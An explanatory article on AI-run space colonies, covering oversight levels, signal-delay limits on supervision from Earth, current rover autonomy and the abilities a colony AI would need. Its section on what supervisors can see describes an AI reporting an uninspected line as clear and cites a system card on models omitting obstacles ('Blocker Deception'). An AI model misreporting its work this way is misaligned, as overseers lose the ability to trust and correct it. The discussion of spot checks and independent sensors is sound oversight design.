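# Space colonies run by autonomous AI, and how much human oversight they would need

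## What it means for an AI to run a colony

A space colony run by artificial intelligence (AI) would be a lasting installation beyond Earth whose machinery an AI operates, repairs and expands, whether or not any people live there. In this sense, a colony maintains and extends itself, so the International Space Station, which depends on cargo from Earth, does not qualify. Nobody has yet built such a colony, though scientists have written about the idea since the first half of the twentieth century.

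A recurring practical question is who decides what to do when the AI in charge has no procedure to follow. Suppose a colony's power plant starts to fail in a way its founders never thought of. Somebody has to decide what to switch off, which repair to try and how much risk to take. That could be the AI itself, the residents (if there are any) or controllers on Earth, who will hear of the fault late.

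Such surprises are common in spaceflight. Vera's *From Space to Street* (2025) reports an average of 1.7 incidents a year on the space station that needed urgent diagnosis, and about three significant incidents on each Apollo mission. The station's written procedures are only "one failure deep". For anything worse, the crew relies on about 70 flight controllers, who work in three daily shifts and have about 660 years of combined console experience.

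Wu's *Human-Systems Integration Challenges and Opportunities in Earth Independent Operations* retraces the Starliner capsule's approach to the International Space Station in June 2024. The episode gives an idea of what mission controllers do. The capsule lost thrusters one after another. After the third failure, the crew could no longer call off the docking, and after the fourth, the astronaut Butch Wilmore could not fully control the craft. Controllers in Houston worked out a response on the spot, close to the limits of the flight rules or outside them. Test firings brought back four of the five thrusters that had failed, and the capsule docked. In a distant colony, much of the work those controllers did would fall to the AI.

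### Three kinds of colony

The simplest case is a robotic outpost, where machines work and nobody lives. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes an early example, a self-replicating lunar factory proposed in a 1980 NASA summer study. Current plans also include robots that build on the Moon. When something new happens at an outpost, the AI can often respond as spacecraft already do. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes how a probe puts itself into a "safe" mode after a navigation failure, how a Mars rover stops or backs up at an unexpected obstacle, and how such machines wait for orders when a situation is truly new. Waiting reduces an outpost's production, and the cold may damage equipment, but no residents are put at risk.

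When a reactor is failing, an AI-run settlement with human residents can't wait nearly as long as an uncrewed outpost, because the residents depend on the reactor for air and heat. But the residents can also inspect the reactor themselves, question the AI's diagnosis and, if the designers gave them a switch, overrule the AI.

An AI on an interstellar mission could rarely wait for human help or rely on it. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. A seedship is an uncrewed ship whose AI would build a habitat and then raise the first human residents from embryos or genetic data. Hein and Baxter sort AI probes into four types and call the type that prepares a habitat a Founder. The physicist Max Tegmark has gone further and imagined probes that set up a superintelligent AI on arrival, which then assembles embryos or even adult humans. The historical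 survey *More Recent Developments* describes this idea as barely credible. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) includes a possible mission with no humans at all, in which an AI replicates and colonises star systems by itself.

With a probe, the colony is what it builds when it stops. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980), a 443-tonne seed lands on a moon of a giant planet and grows into a factory over 500 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to make the next starship. A colony can also change from one kind to another. An outpost becomes a settlement when people move in, and a seedship's base is an outpost until the first child is born.

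### Four degrees of oversight

People can keep four degrees of control over an AI's decisions: they can approve each act, approve plans, review actions afterwards with the power to correct them, or give only founding instructions. The example of the failing power plant shows the differences well, and such plants are close to being built. NASA (2026) has renewed a partnership with the US Department of Energy to develop a fission reactor for the lunar surface by 2030. The goal, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is for it to run autonomously for at least ten years without maintenance or refuelling.

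Suppose a colony's reactor has lost a third of its output. Two sensors give conflicting readings about whether the cause is a blocked coolant line or a damaged generator, and the fix for one would make the other worse. Batteries will power essential systems for five days.

When a person must approve each act, the AI proposes a single step, such as closing one valve, and waits. The person agrees or refuses, looks at the result, and considers the next proposal. The space station comes fairly close to this today. Csank, Soeder and colleagues write in *An Autonomous Power Controller for the NASA Human Deep Space Gateway* that the station's electrical hardware isolates a short circuit automatically, but people on the ground read the telemetry, devise the recovery and send the commands. Even the strictest oversight therefore leaves immediate protective responses, such as tripping a circuit breaker,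 to the machine.

With plan approval, people on Earth decide on whole plans instead of single actions. The AI sends them a complete plan: shut down the furnaces, test the coolant line, flush it if it is blocked, and otherwise rebuild the generator from spares. They amend or accept the plan, and the AI carries out the steps without asking again. But a plan can leave cases out. If the test shows that the line and the generator are both sound, the AI has to either stop and ask or treat its permission as covering a case that nobody approved.

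With review afterwards, the AI repairs the plant and then reports. The reviewers can reverse what it did, change its priorities for the next emergency, or replace its software. For a crewed station beyond low Earth orbit, Csank and colleagues propose something between review afterwards and approval of plans. Their onboard power controller has three states. In the normal state, it carries out an agreed schedule. In an emergency, it reroutes power and sheds the lowest-priority loads. In the restorative state, when the system is stable but some loads are still off, it draws up and executes a recovery plan. A higher-level program, the "vehicle manager", makes critical decisions until mission control can advise. Mission control also sends long-term objectives and monitors the whole system.

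This kind of review is useful only to the extent that reviewers can correct what the AI does. They need truthful records and an AI that accepts correction. Even then, some acts can't be undone. If the AI cut power to a store of frozen embryos to save the reactor, reviewers could not restore the embryos by changing the rule.

An AI with only founding instructions makes decisions using what its makers built into it before launch, which might include a ranking of priorities and a way of weighing one risk against another. It may still send messages home. The computers in Freitas's design, for example, respond to "emergencies and unexpected events" and send status reports to the civilisation that launched them. Such reports do not amount to review if the people who receive them cannot change anything.

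One colony can have several of these arrangements at once. Its founders might let the AI replace a pump and report it later, but require their approval for any plan to build a second reactor. A colony can also move from one arrangement to another without anyone choosing it. If the main antenna breaks, an AI that needed approval for every act would have only its founding instructions to follow.

### Oversight by whom

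The degrees describe how much is left to the AI, but not who oversees it. People on Earth, the colony's residents and other AIs can all oversee it, and a colony may have oversight from one of these groups but not another.

NASA's plans for Mars shift decisions from the ground to the crew. In Wu's scheme, ground control starts with full command of the vehicle. As the round-trip delay grows (the time for a signal to reach the crew and a reply to return), it hands the crew first the commanding, then the guidance, then the support for urgent decisions. The last role it keeps is helping to solve problems. Vera adds onboard software, which would automate as much as is safe. The crew would observe, solve problems flexibly, and be able to inhibit the automation, while Earth would manage everything that is not urgent.

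Residents can be present and still lack the expertise to oversee the AI. NASA formally lists the risk that a deep-space crew without today's level of ground support may be unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions. A settler who can veto the AI's repair but cannot tell a blocked coolant line from a damaged generator will mostly approve what the AI proposes. The same problem arises on a seedship, which has no residents at first. Its first residents are children whom the AI raises and teaches, so they learn most of what they know about judging the AI from the AI itself.

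Engineers proposed using machines to oversee other machines nearly as early as they began designing AI-run colonies. Freitas included robots called Verifiers in the star factory to check samples of other robots' output against the specifications, partly to guard against error and mismanagement by the factory's own computers. The Verifiers account for about 390 of the factory's roughly 346,000 tonnes, or about a thousandth of its mass. A Verifier can catch a flawed turbine blade, but it would not detect that the computers had begun making flawless turbines for a purpose nobody intended. A second AI assigned to detect that might share the fault if the same people had trained both in the same way.

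### Capability, purpose and delegation

An AI can fail the colony because it can't do the job or because it does a different job from the one it was given, and researchers use different terms for these two failures.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI capable of the full range of human cognitive work, at least as well as people do it. Hein contrasts it with specialised AI, which solves narrow tasks such as chess, and associates it with problems that call for common sense, creativity and some model of the world. Hein reserves the term for an intelligence superior to that of humans today, while Hein and Baxter require only a similar or higher level across a broad range of tasks. Generality matters because a colony may face problems that no one foresaw. Hein and Baxter reason that a probe whose AI has learned only from conditions in the Solar System would have an expected success close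 to zero in sufficiently different surroundings.

Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers intended. A colony's founders might want the residents kept alive, while the AI learns in training to keep the reactor's output high. For years the two goals would lead to the same actions, since high output keeps the residents alive, but they would conflict when safety required a shutdown. Even a highly capable AI can be misaligned in this way, and a perfectly aligned one can still wreck the plant by misreading the sensors.

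Economists have a pair of words for the relation between founders and AI. The principal is the party that delegates a task, and the agent is the party that carries it out; the aims of the two may differ, and so may their knowledge. A homeowner and a builder are the usual sort of example. The homeowner cannot see inside the walls, and the builder knows it. In a colony the founders are the principal and the AI is the agent, at least to begin with. After a century the founders are dead, the residents may think of themselves as the principal, and the AI may have delegated most of the work to lesser AIs whose principal it has become. ("Agent" has a looser meaning in computer science, where it can be any system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time in pursuit of an agenda.)

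### From self-copying automata to star probes

Self-replication entered the subject in the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complex as itself. The machine would seem to need a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of these early designs, explains how von Neumann avoided this by dividing the machine into a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. The building unit reads a tape of instructions and makes whatever machine the tape describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself. The control unit coordinates the two. When the tape describes the machine itself, the building unit makes a new body and the copying unit makes a tape to go with it. The new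 machine can then reproduce in the same way.

In von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, changes to a machine's instruction tape pass to its offspring. Von Neumann saw this as a way to produce increasingly complex machines. For a colony meant to keep to its founders' plan, it looks more like a hazard, though how serious a hazard is disputed. The theory also left out fuel, energy and self-maintenance.

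The idea of sending a machine to exercise judgement far from home owes more to Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer who had joined Stanford's electrical engineering department in the 1950s (Centauri Dreams, *Thinking About Bracewell Probes*, 2026). In *Communications from Superior Galactic Communities*, Bracewell (1960) supposed that the nearest advanced society might be more than 100 light years away, with a thousand likely stars within the same range. That society might send a probe to each star rather than run a thousand powerful transmitters for years in case someone was listening. Each probe would carry a large store of information and "a complex computer". It would listen for radio signals, repeat them back to attract attention, and then hold a conversation. Because a reply from the home planet would take two centuries or more, the probe could answer questions on its makers' behalf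 without consulting them.

Several people then combined the idea of a travelling machine with that of a self-copying one, though J. D. Bernal had proposed self-reproducing spacecraft as early as 1929. The computer scientist Michael Arbib revived the idea in 1974 and asked, "What if they start to mutate?" People often call these spacecraft "von Neumann probes", but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that von Neumann ever described one. They credit Freitas's 1980 paper with the first quantitative engineering analysis of a complete self-replicating probe. Freitas has an obvious interest in that ranking, but the paper does analyse the mass, power and materials of each machine. It also applies von Neumann's trick. Each of the probe's six memory stores holds the plans for the ship and the factory, along with instructions for copying its contents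 onto a blank unit, but no store contains a full description of itself.

The physicist Frank Tipler described the same machine at almost the same time, for a different purpose. According to the editors' note to a Catalan translation, Tipler (1981), the original journal received his paper in November 1979, before Freitas's design appeared. Tipler argued that any species capable of interstellar communication would eventually build self-replicating probes. Those probes would be everywhere by now, he reasoned, and since we see none, no such species exists.

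Tipler and Freitas described the link between the probe and its makers differently. Tipler, as *More Recent Developments* quotes the paper, wrote of the species that "controls" the machine, and held that the probe could never become obsolete because its makers could instruct it by radio to build their latest devices. Such a probe would have to obey messages sent years earlier by people it would never meet. Freitas wrote that each probe would become "an independent agent", which would require a machine that can be left to itself for a thousand years.

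An AI-run colony raises two separate questions. The first is whether an AI could do all the colony's work alone, including dealing with unforeseen failures. The second is what would make an AI with that ability do the work the colony's founders wanted.

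## How distance limits supervision from Earth

People on Earth could help a colony's AI with a failure it could not handle, or stop it from doing something they never wanted. In both cases, they would need to learn of the problem and get a reply back in time. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and a better transmitter cannot make them faster.

### Delays and blackouts

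The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, which gives a round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds. Soviet operators coped with that delay in the 1970s, when they drove two Lunokhod rovers on the Moon from Earth. Mars is between 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so its delay ranges from about 6 to 44 minutes. For Jupiter's moons, the delay is about 65 to 108 minutes. *Exploration on autopilot* (Stahl, 2025) gives a round figure of an hour for worlds such as Europa, one of those moons, which is close to the minimum. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.4 light years away, so sending a message there and receiving a reply would take nearly nine years.

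Roughly every two years, Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth, an alignment called solar conjunction. NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft during this time because hot, ionised gas from the Sun can corrupt a radio command and make a spacecraft do something unexpected. *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's Mars rovers, describes a two-week pause in November 2023. The rovers and orbiters kept collecting limited data. Before such a pause, engineers send the spacecraft a list of simple commands to carry out in the meantime.

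Mars is also near its farthest point from Earth during conjunction, so the longest delay coincides with the break in contact. Any fault that needs help from Earth has to wait until contact resumes. In January 2026, NASA was trying to regain contact with MAVEN, an orbiter that studies the Martian atmosphere, but had to wait for Mars to come out from behind the Sun before it could resume the attempt (NASA, 2026). Engineers could keep a colony in contact by sending messages around the Sun through a relay spacecraft stationed well to one side, though the delay would be slightly longer.

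### When help can arrive in time

When something goes wrong, a report travels to Earth, people there decide what to do, and their command travels back. Earth can prevent the harm only if

round-trip delay + deciding time < time until the harm is irreversible

where both sides count from the moment the colony sends its report. If the colony notices the fault late, part of the time on the right has already gone.

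When Mars is farthest from Earth, a signal takes about 44 minutes to make the round trip. If controllers deliberate for an hour, their command arrives 104 minutes after the colony sent its report, so the colony must handle alone any emergency that develops faster than that, including most fires and burst air lines. Asking the colony one question first adds another 44 minutes, which brings the delay to almost two and a half hours. When Mars is nearest, the delay without a question is still 66 minutes, because the controllers still need an hour to deliberate.

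An hour is also fast by present standards. On long drives, the Perseverance rover's estimate of its own position can drift by up to 35 metres, and for its first five years on Mars, people had to correct the error. The rover sent a panorama to Earth, mapping experts matched it with pictures from orbit, and the team sent back the rover's location along with its next instructions. The signals travelled for less than an hour in total, but the whole process could take a day or more, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026).

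Slower emergencies leave much more time for supervision from Earth. In the earlier example of a failing reactor, the batteries last five days, or 7,200 minutes. Earth and the colony could complete 69 exchanges of 104 minutes in that time, enough for Earth to approve the repair one step at a time. If each exchange took a day, they could complete about five, enough to approve a plan and amend it once or twice. If the reactor failed on the first day of a two-week conjunction pause, they could complete none before the batteries ran out, and the AI would have to rely on the instructions it already had.

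Bigger batteries, spare air and a safe mode can therefore give supervisors more time to step in before a harm becomes irreversible. But waiting also uses up power. Robohub's *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves* gives the example of a rover near the lunar south pole, where a crater rim can block the link to a relay satellite for an entire trip. While the rover waits in the dark for orders, it drains a battery that it can't recharge until it is back in sunlight. Even on the Moon, where the delay is only 2.6 seconds, supervisors may therefore be unable to step in.

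For a colony at Alpha Centauri, the same sum comes to 8.7 years plus an hour, which is negligible by comparison. Controllers would learn of the reactor failure more than four years after the batteries had run out. Answers to less urgent questions would also come too late. If a seedship's AI asked Earth how to teach a difficult ten-year-old, the answer would arrive when the child was almost nineteen.

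A few decisions could wait that long. Freitas's factory, for example, needs 500 years to build its next starship. An AI that described its plans for the ship and waited for permission would add less than 2 per cent to the schedule. People on Earth could veto such a project, provided the AI waited. If it started without permission, they would find out more than four years later, and their order to stop would take more than four years to arrive.

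With an hour's deliberation in every case, the limits work out as follows.

| Location | Round-trip delay | Fastest harm Earth could prevent | Closest oversight that remains practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | About 1 hour, or less if controllers decide faster | Approval of each act, while the link holds |
| Mars, nearest | 6 minutes | 66 minutes | Approval of plans; of single acts in slow work |
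| Mars, farthest | 44 minutes | 104 minutes; nothing during a conjunction pause | Approval of plans in advance, review afterwards |
| Jupiter's moons | 65 to 108 minutes | 125 to 168 minutes | Approval of plans, review afterwards |
| Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years | 8.7 years | Founding instructions; approval only of projects that can wait nine years |

Reviewing an AI's decisions afterwards tolerates delay better than approving them beforehand, because reviewers only need to correct a mistake before it happens again. If the AI on Mars followed a bad rule, reviewers could replace the rule within a day or so. An AI at Alpha Centauri could keep repeating the mistake for almost nine years before a correction reached it. That delay would also make it hard for a state to meet its legal duty of continuing supervision.

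The communication delay with Earth is more than a thousand times longer at Jupiter than at the Moon. People on Earth can still approve plans at either distance, but by Jupiter they have lost control over fast events. Supervision changes far more between Jupiter and Alpha Centauri, where almost nothing that a colony does from day to day could wait for an answer.

### What supervisors can see

Even a supervisor with plenty of time can judge only what the colony sends, and deep-space links are slow, often slower than dial-up internet. According to Stahl, one instrument on a Europa lander might collect 40 times more data in a minute than the lander could send home in its entire lifetime. The whole mission could therefore return only about a second and a half of that instrument's measurements.

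Software on the spacecraft therefore has to choose what people will see. NASA's Mars rovers, starting with Opportunity, which landed in 2004, have scanned their own wide-angle pictures and picked out spots to photograph in detail. According to Stahl, the European Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars and NASA's Dragonfly on Saturn's moon Titan, both due to launch in 2028, will go further by using AI to summarise measurements and decide which to send. The AI will probably pick out any spectacular find before scientists know of it.

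A colony could send data to Earth faster than a lander can, since it could build large antennas and power them from a reactor. But its thousands of machines would also produce far more data, and somebody on Earth would have to read it. The space station alone already keeps a large team of flight controllers busy. Even with a faster link, the founders would still need the AI to condense its records into an amount that a team of people could read.

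This complicates oversight because the system that writes the summary is the one under review. If the colony's AI can't open the access panel to inspect the reactor's coolant line, it might infer from temperature readings that the line is probably clear, then report that it is clear. Every number in the report may be correct, but the reviewers would be approving a repair based on an inspection that never took place.

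Current language models leave out things of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

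The tests did not involve spacecraft, and OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. But the problem got worse in newer models that had improved in other respects, and it would be harder to catch in a colony. Someone using a coding agent can open the folder and see that the file is missing, while reviewers on Earth could check a coolant line on Mars only through the colony's own instruments.

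Founders could give some sensors a separate transmitter that the AI cannot alter, and reviewers could ask at random for the raw data behind a few of the AI's statements. Spot checks need little bandwidth, and they give the AI a reason to report accurately throughout, since it can't tell which statements the reviewers will pick. On Mars, the raw data could arrive the same day. At Alpha Centauri, the request and reply would take 8.7 years, and the AI would have to keep all its records at least until the request came. The AI would also have to repair the separate transmitter when it broke, which would give it a chance to alter the transmitter.

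### What spacecraft already decide for themselves

Mars rovers have driven themselves for part of their routes since 2004 because nobody can steer them in real time. Perseverance's system, AutoNav, maps the ground from stereo images and steers around the hazards it detects. People choose the destination and mark "keep-out zones" that AutoNav must avoid even if it detects no hazards there.

AutoNav does most of the rover's driving, but its exact share depends on how it is counted. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the autonomous share at over 90 per cent of the 42.3 kilometres covered by 11 December 2025. However, its breakdown by driving mode attributes 75 per cent of the distance to the standard self-driving mode and 23 per cent to a mode that follows the path sent from Earth. The 75 per cent figure is easier to trust because the paper gives the distances needed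 to check it. Even that is far higher than the figure for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) puts at about 5 per cent.

On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, farther than any rover had driven in one Martian day, and steered itself for 403 of them. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* gives 699.9 metres as the rover's longest drive without human review, set earlier on the flat crater floor. On 11 October 2026, its total reached 45.22 kilometres, breaking Opportunity's record for distance driven beyond Earth.

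People still step in when the rover's own safety rules don't suit the situation. In late 2024, Perseverance had to cross 75 metres of ground so featureless that its software, which measures movement by tracking features between pictures, kept failing. The failures cut short the first two drives. For the third, the planners switched off the usual protection and wrote a substitute that required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because, according to its design specifications, the rover can free itself even after its wheels have turned that far without moving it forward. They also knew from the earlier drives that the ground was firm.

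The rover had a sound rule for when to stop, but people had to work out that it was too strict for this stretch and how far they could safely relax it. They had the specifications and days to think. A distant colony's AI would need to make such judgements alone to do open-ended work.

In December 2025, JPL let an AI do some of the route planning as well. Planners normally study the terrain and set waypoints, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. For two drives, engineers gave that job to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and supplied it with orbital pictures, slope data and lessons from years of driving. The model set the waypoints and then revised them. Perseverance drove 210 metres along the first route on 8 December and 246 metres along the second on 10 December.

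JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the route as made without input from human planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's drivers reviewed the plan and made minor changes. Ground-level images that the model had not been given showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely. Before sending the commands, the engineers also ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

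These drives were a case of plan approval, with an AI as the planner. The model ran on Earth, so using it did not avoid the signal delay, but the engineers estimate that it would halve the time they spend on route planning. Saving that much labour is a reason to delegate at any distance. Stahl reports that NASA's science directorate spent $2.4 billion on running its missions in the 2010s.

In February 2026, Perseverance began to work out its own position in regular operations, another task that people had done until then. It compares a panorama with an orbital map in its memory and finds its position to within 25 centimetres in about two minutes. Getting the position from Earth used to take a day or more. The processor it uses has some damaged memory, so the software repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two results agree. On 2 February, the first attempt failed and the next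 two matched. JPL writes that the team can now command drives of "potentially unlimited distances". People still pick the destination and upload the map.

Some spacecraft have operated without supervision when there was no time for it. In 2022, an onboard algorithm controlled NASA's DART probe for the whole final phase of its flight and steered it into the asteroid Dimorphos. People had chosen the target and the purpose years earlier.

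NASA plans to let machines make more of their own decisions with CADRE, a group of three small rovers that will map a patch of the Moon's near side together for about two weeks. According to Robohub, the rovers will elect a leader, divide the work and change the plan when one runs low on charge. NASA wants to show that such a group can gather data without direct commands from Earth. People have set the task, the region and the length of the test, but they will not approve each move.

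The CADRE rovers have not yet left Earth. They are due to fly on IM-3, the third lunar lander from Intuitive Machines. NASA earlier gave a launch window that extended into early 2026, and a Robohub article in September still put the launch late in the year. NASA's *Moon Base* launch schedule now lists IM-3 for early 2027. In November, Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reported that the company's contract for the mission was about 94 per cent complete and that delays had added to its losses.

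With a delay of 2.6 seconds, controllers could direct the CADRE rovers themselves for much of the mission. NASA will instead let the rovers make their own decisions where people can still take over, which is a safer way to learn how they behave than first sending them somewhere beyond human control.

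## What the AI would have to be able to do

If the CADRE rovers get into trouble on the Moon, controllers on Earth can take over within seconds. They could not do that for an AI at Alpha Centauri, so it would have to arrive with every skill its mission required or learn the missing ones there. A probe that photographs a planet would need far fewer skills than one that builds a town on it.

### Four kinds of probe

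Hein and Baxter list these skills in a paper that draws on novels as well as engineering studies. Hein is a space systems engineer and Baxter is a science fiction novelist (Centauri Dreams, *Artificial Intelligence and the Starship*, 2019).

Their simplest probe, the Explorer, carries out a science mission that people planned before launch, in a star system whose main features they already know. It can make spare parts, but only from designs it brought with it. A Philosopher plans its own research. It notices something unexpected, proposes an explanation and tests it. It may also use local material to build smaller probes or copies of itself. A Founder uses local material on a much larger scale to build a habitat for people, and might alter a whole planet to suit them. An Ambassador handles a first meeting with an extraterrestrial civilisation.

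| Probe | Tasks on Hein and Baxter's list |
|---|---|
| Explorer | Recognising images and patterns in signals |
| Philosopher | The Explorer's tasks, plus devising and testing scientific hypotheses |
| Founder | The Philosopher's tasks, plus finding and processing resources, designing, building, and checking that the result works |
| Ambassador | The Philosopher's tasks, plus translating unknown languages and holding conversations |

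Hein and Baxter's list of tasks does not quite fit their descriptions of the AI types. They class self-replicating probes as Philosophers but assign mining, design and construction only to the Founder, and a probe that copies itself needs all three. They assign conversation only to the Ambassador, although a Founder on a seedship would have to raise children, which they say elsewhere in the paper calls for sophisticated social interaction. The list also omits maintenance and teaching, though both appear in their opening survey of what AI could do in space. The Founder's tasks are therefore best read as a minimum for a colony.

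### A score for general ability

Hein and Baxter compare the probes using a measure of intelligence that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel adapted from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and defined it as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments.

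Their score works as follows. Place an agent π in an environment μ, where it earns rewards that can never add up to more than 1, and call the total it can expect V. Then add up V over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, giving simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

K(μ) is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.

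A colony will never meet most of those environments. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, therefore allowed other weights, to reflect the surroundings and goals that a particular agent actually has. In Hein and Baxter's version, the formula is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, which can represent how likely the agent is to face it, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in that environment. V is how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve over a period T, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum runs over every combination of environment, goal and period. Goertzel calls the result "pragmatic general intelligence".

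Suppose a Mars colony has one goal, a steady power supply, and V is the share of the needed power that the AI delivers over a year. An ordinary year has a weight of 0.8 and a year with a long dust storm 0.2. One AI delivers 98 per cent of the power in an ordinary year and 10 per cent in a stormy one, so it scores 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.804. Another delivers 80 per cent in both and scores 0.80. The first AI scores slightly higher, though the colony's residents would be unlikely to survive a storm on a tenth of the power they need.

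The formula also treats wide and narrow ability alike. In Hein and Baxter's example, an AI that expects 0.2 on each of two goals gets the same total as one that expects 0.4 on a single goal. Goertzel measured breadth separately. His "intellectual breadth" is high when an agent's success is spread evenly over many situations, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes it as largely independent of how well the agent performs. Hein and Baxter do not use this measure, although it bears more directly on whether a colony needs general AI than the formula does.

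They also drop a factor from Goertzel's formula that equals 1 when a time period makes sense for a goal and 0 when it does not. With that factor, a good week would add nothing to an AI's score for raising a child, which would depend on the whole upbringing.

Legg and Hutter's original is a theoretical definition, and nobody can apply it directly to a real machine. Hein and Baxter don't calculate a score for any probe either. They use the symbols to put the probes in order, and they place the Founder at least as high as the Philosopher. Their reasoning is that a Founder has more goals and stricter ones, because a habitat earns a reward near 1 only if it meets a series of safety conditions. From this they conclude that

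V(Founder) ≥ V(Philosopher)

They then assume that both probes face the same weights for environments and goals, which gives

Π(Founder) ≥ Π(Philosopher)

The last step is simple arithmetic, but the conclusion about V does not follow from the reasons given, because harder goals normally lower an agent's score. Hein and Baxter have shown that the Founder's job demands more ability, but the Founder's AI will have that ability only if its makers refuse to launch it otherwise. They also concede that a Philosopher might do better at some goals, such as devising hypotheses, so the ranking depends on how the goals are weighted. The Founder ranks higher if building counts for a lot, since the Philosopher can hardly build, but the Philosopher could rank higher if discovery counts for more. The ranking is more useful as a requirement for engineers to meet before launch than as a prediction about the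 probes.

### Whether narrow AI would be enough

Hein and Baxter think most interstellar missions could do without AGI. Each task on the list is specific, so a set of narrow but very capable programs could in principle carry it out. They make an exception for missions whose tasks themselves require general abilities, such as the Founder. Hein put the condition slightly differently in 2016, writing that a probe needs general intelligence if its problems are "AI-complete", meaning only an AI with human-level intelligence could solve them. He added that this category changes. Researchers once included human-level image recognition, but specialised programs later learned to do it.

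It is therefore hard to settle whether the AI needs general ability by going down a list of tasks. The better argument for general ability is that some problems fall between tasks. Hein and Baxter write that complex systems produce unexpected phenomena, which take improvisation and creativity to resolve. Suppose a colony has separate narrow AIs for the workshop, the air supply and the greenhouse, each excellent at its job. The workshop switches to a new sealant, which gives off a gas that the air sensors don't measure, and the crops begin to die while every reading stays within its limits. Something in the colony has to work out that the sealant may be harming the crops, and none of the three AIs was designed to do that.

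The same argument applies to an Explorer, which Hein and Baxter expect to deal with unplanned faults during a flight of many years, though they would give it only narrow AI. Even on Mars, Perseverance's planners had to work out for themselves that a sound safety rule was too strict for one stretch of featureless ground. Narrow AI may still be good enough for an Explorer, because its makers can send several and accept that some will fail, which they could not accept for a habitat with people in it.

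In 2018, Hein and Baxter expected AGI around the middle of the century, but AI systems have become more general since then. A general-purpose language model has already planned two drives for the Perseverance rover, and AI has helped mathematicians prove new results. A colony's designers may now find it simpler to give one general model a set of tools than to build dozens of narrow programs. However, mathematical problems are usually fully stated, whereas an AI running a colony would have to work out for itself why the plants in a greenhouse were dying.

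### Building a home and raising children

The seedship is the hardest case because its AI has to build the habitat and then bring up the children with no adult to help. The AI's one advantage over a human crew in building the habitat is that it can take its time. As long as the embryos stay frozen, it can spend decades on construction, run the finished habitat empty for years, and fix whatever breaks. Once the first child is born, it can no longer shut the habitat down for repairs.

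The habitat would also need a living ecosystem. People depend on microbes in their surroundings and in their own bodies, and children may pick up many of them from other people. A seedship would have to carry or make these microbes and introduce them to infants who have never met another human being. Hein and Baxter note that biologists do not understand well how a person's microbial community develops. The AI would also need to adjust the whole ecosystem to local conditions, which they think would challenge human engineers.

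For the second job, Crowl and colleagues suggested in 2012 that androids could act as surrogate parents. Their bodies would allow physical contact, and an expert system with good language skills would do the talking. Hein and Baxter call this "perhaps optimistic". They argue that scientists may need a much better understanding of what other people contribute to a child's development before machines can replace those people.

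Talking to children now looks like the easiest part of raising them, since conversation is routine for current models. But a parent also has to notice that a quiet toddler is ill, or decide whether a fourteen-year-old is ready to go outside in a spacesuit. The AI would have to do this for a whole group of children at once while also running the reactor.

There is little evidence about what happens to children without adults. Hein and Baxter cite a group of deaf children in Nicaragua who developed their own sign language in the 1970s, and suggest that such cases might indicate the minimum support an AI would have to give. But adults fed and looked after those children, so their example concerns only language. Hein and Baxter also cite Kemp's speculation that infants cut off from all adults might invent simple tools and live as hunter-gatherers. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall told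 Kemp that such a group would more likely develop pathologically and die out.

The children would learn values from the AI whether or not its makers planned any. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint a religion or a political outlook, which is partly a question about the residents' rights. They also warn that if the makers leave values out, the children may pick up unplanned ones from the way they are raised. They cite James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, in which robots give the first children whatever they want. Generations later, no one in the colony has ever thought of restricting the supply of anything.

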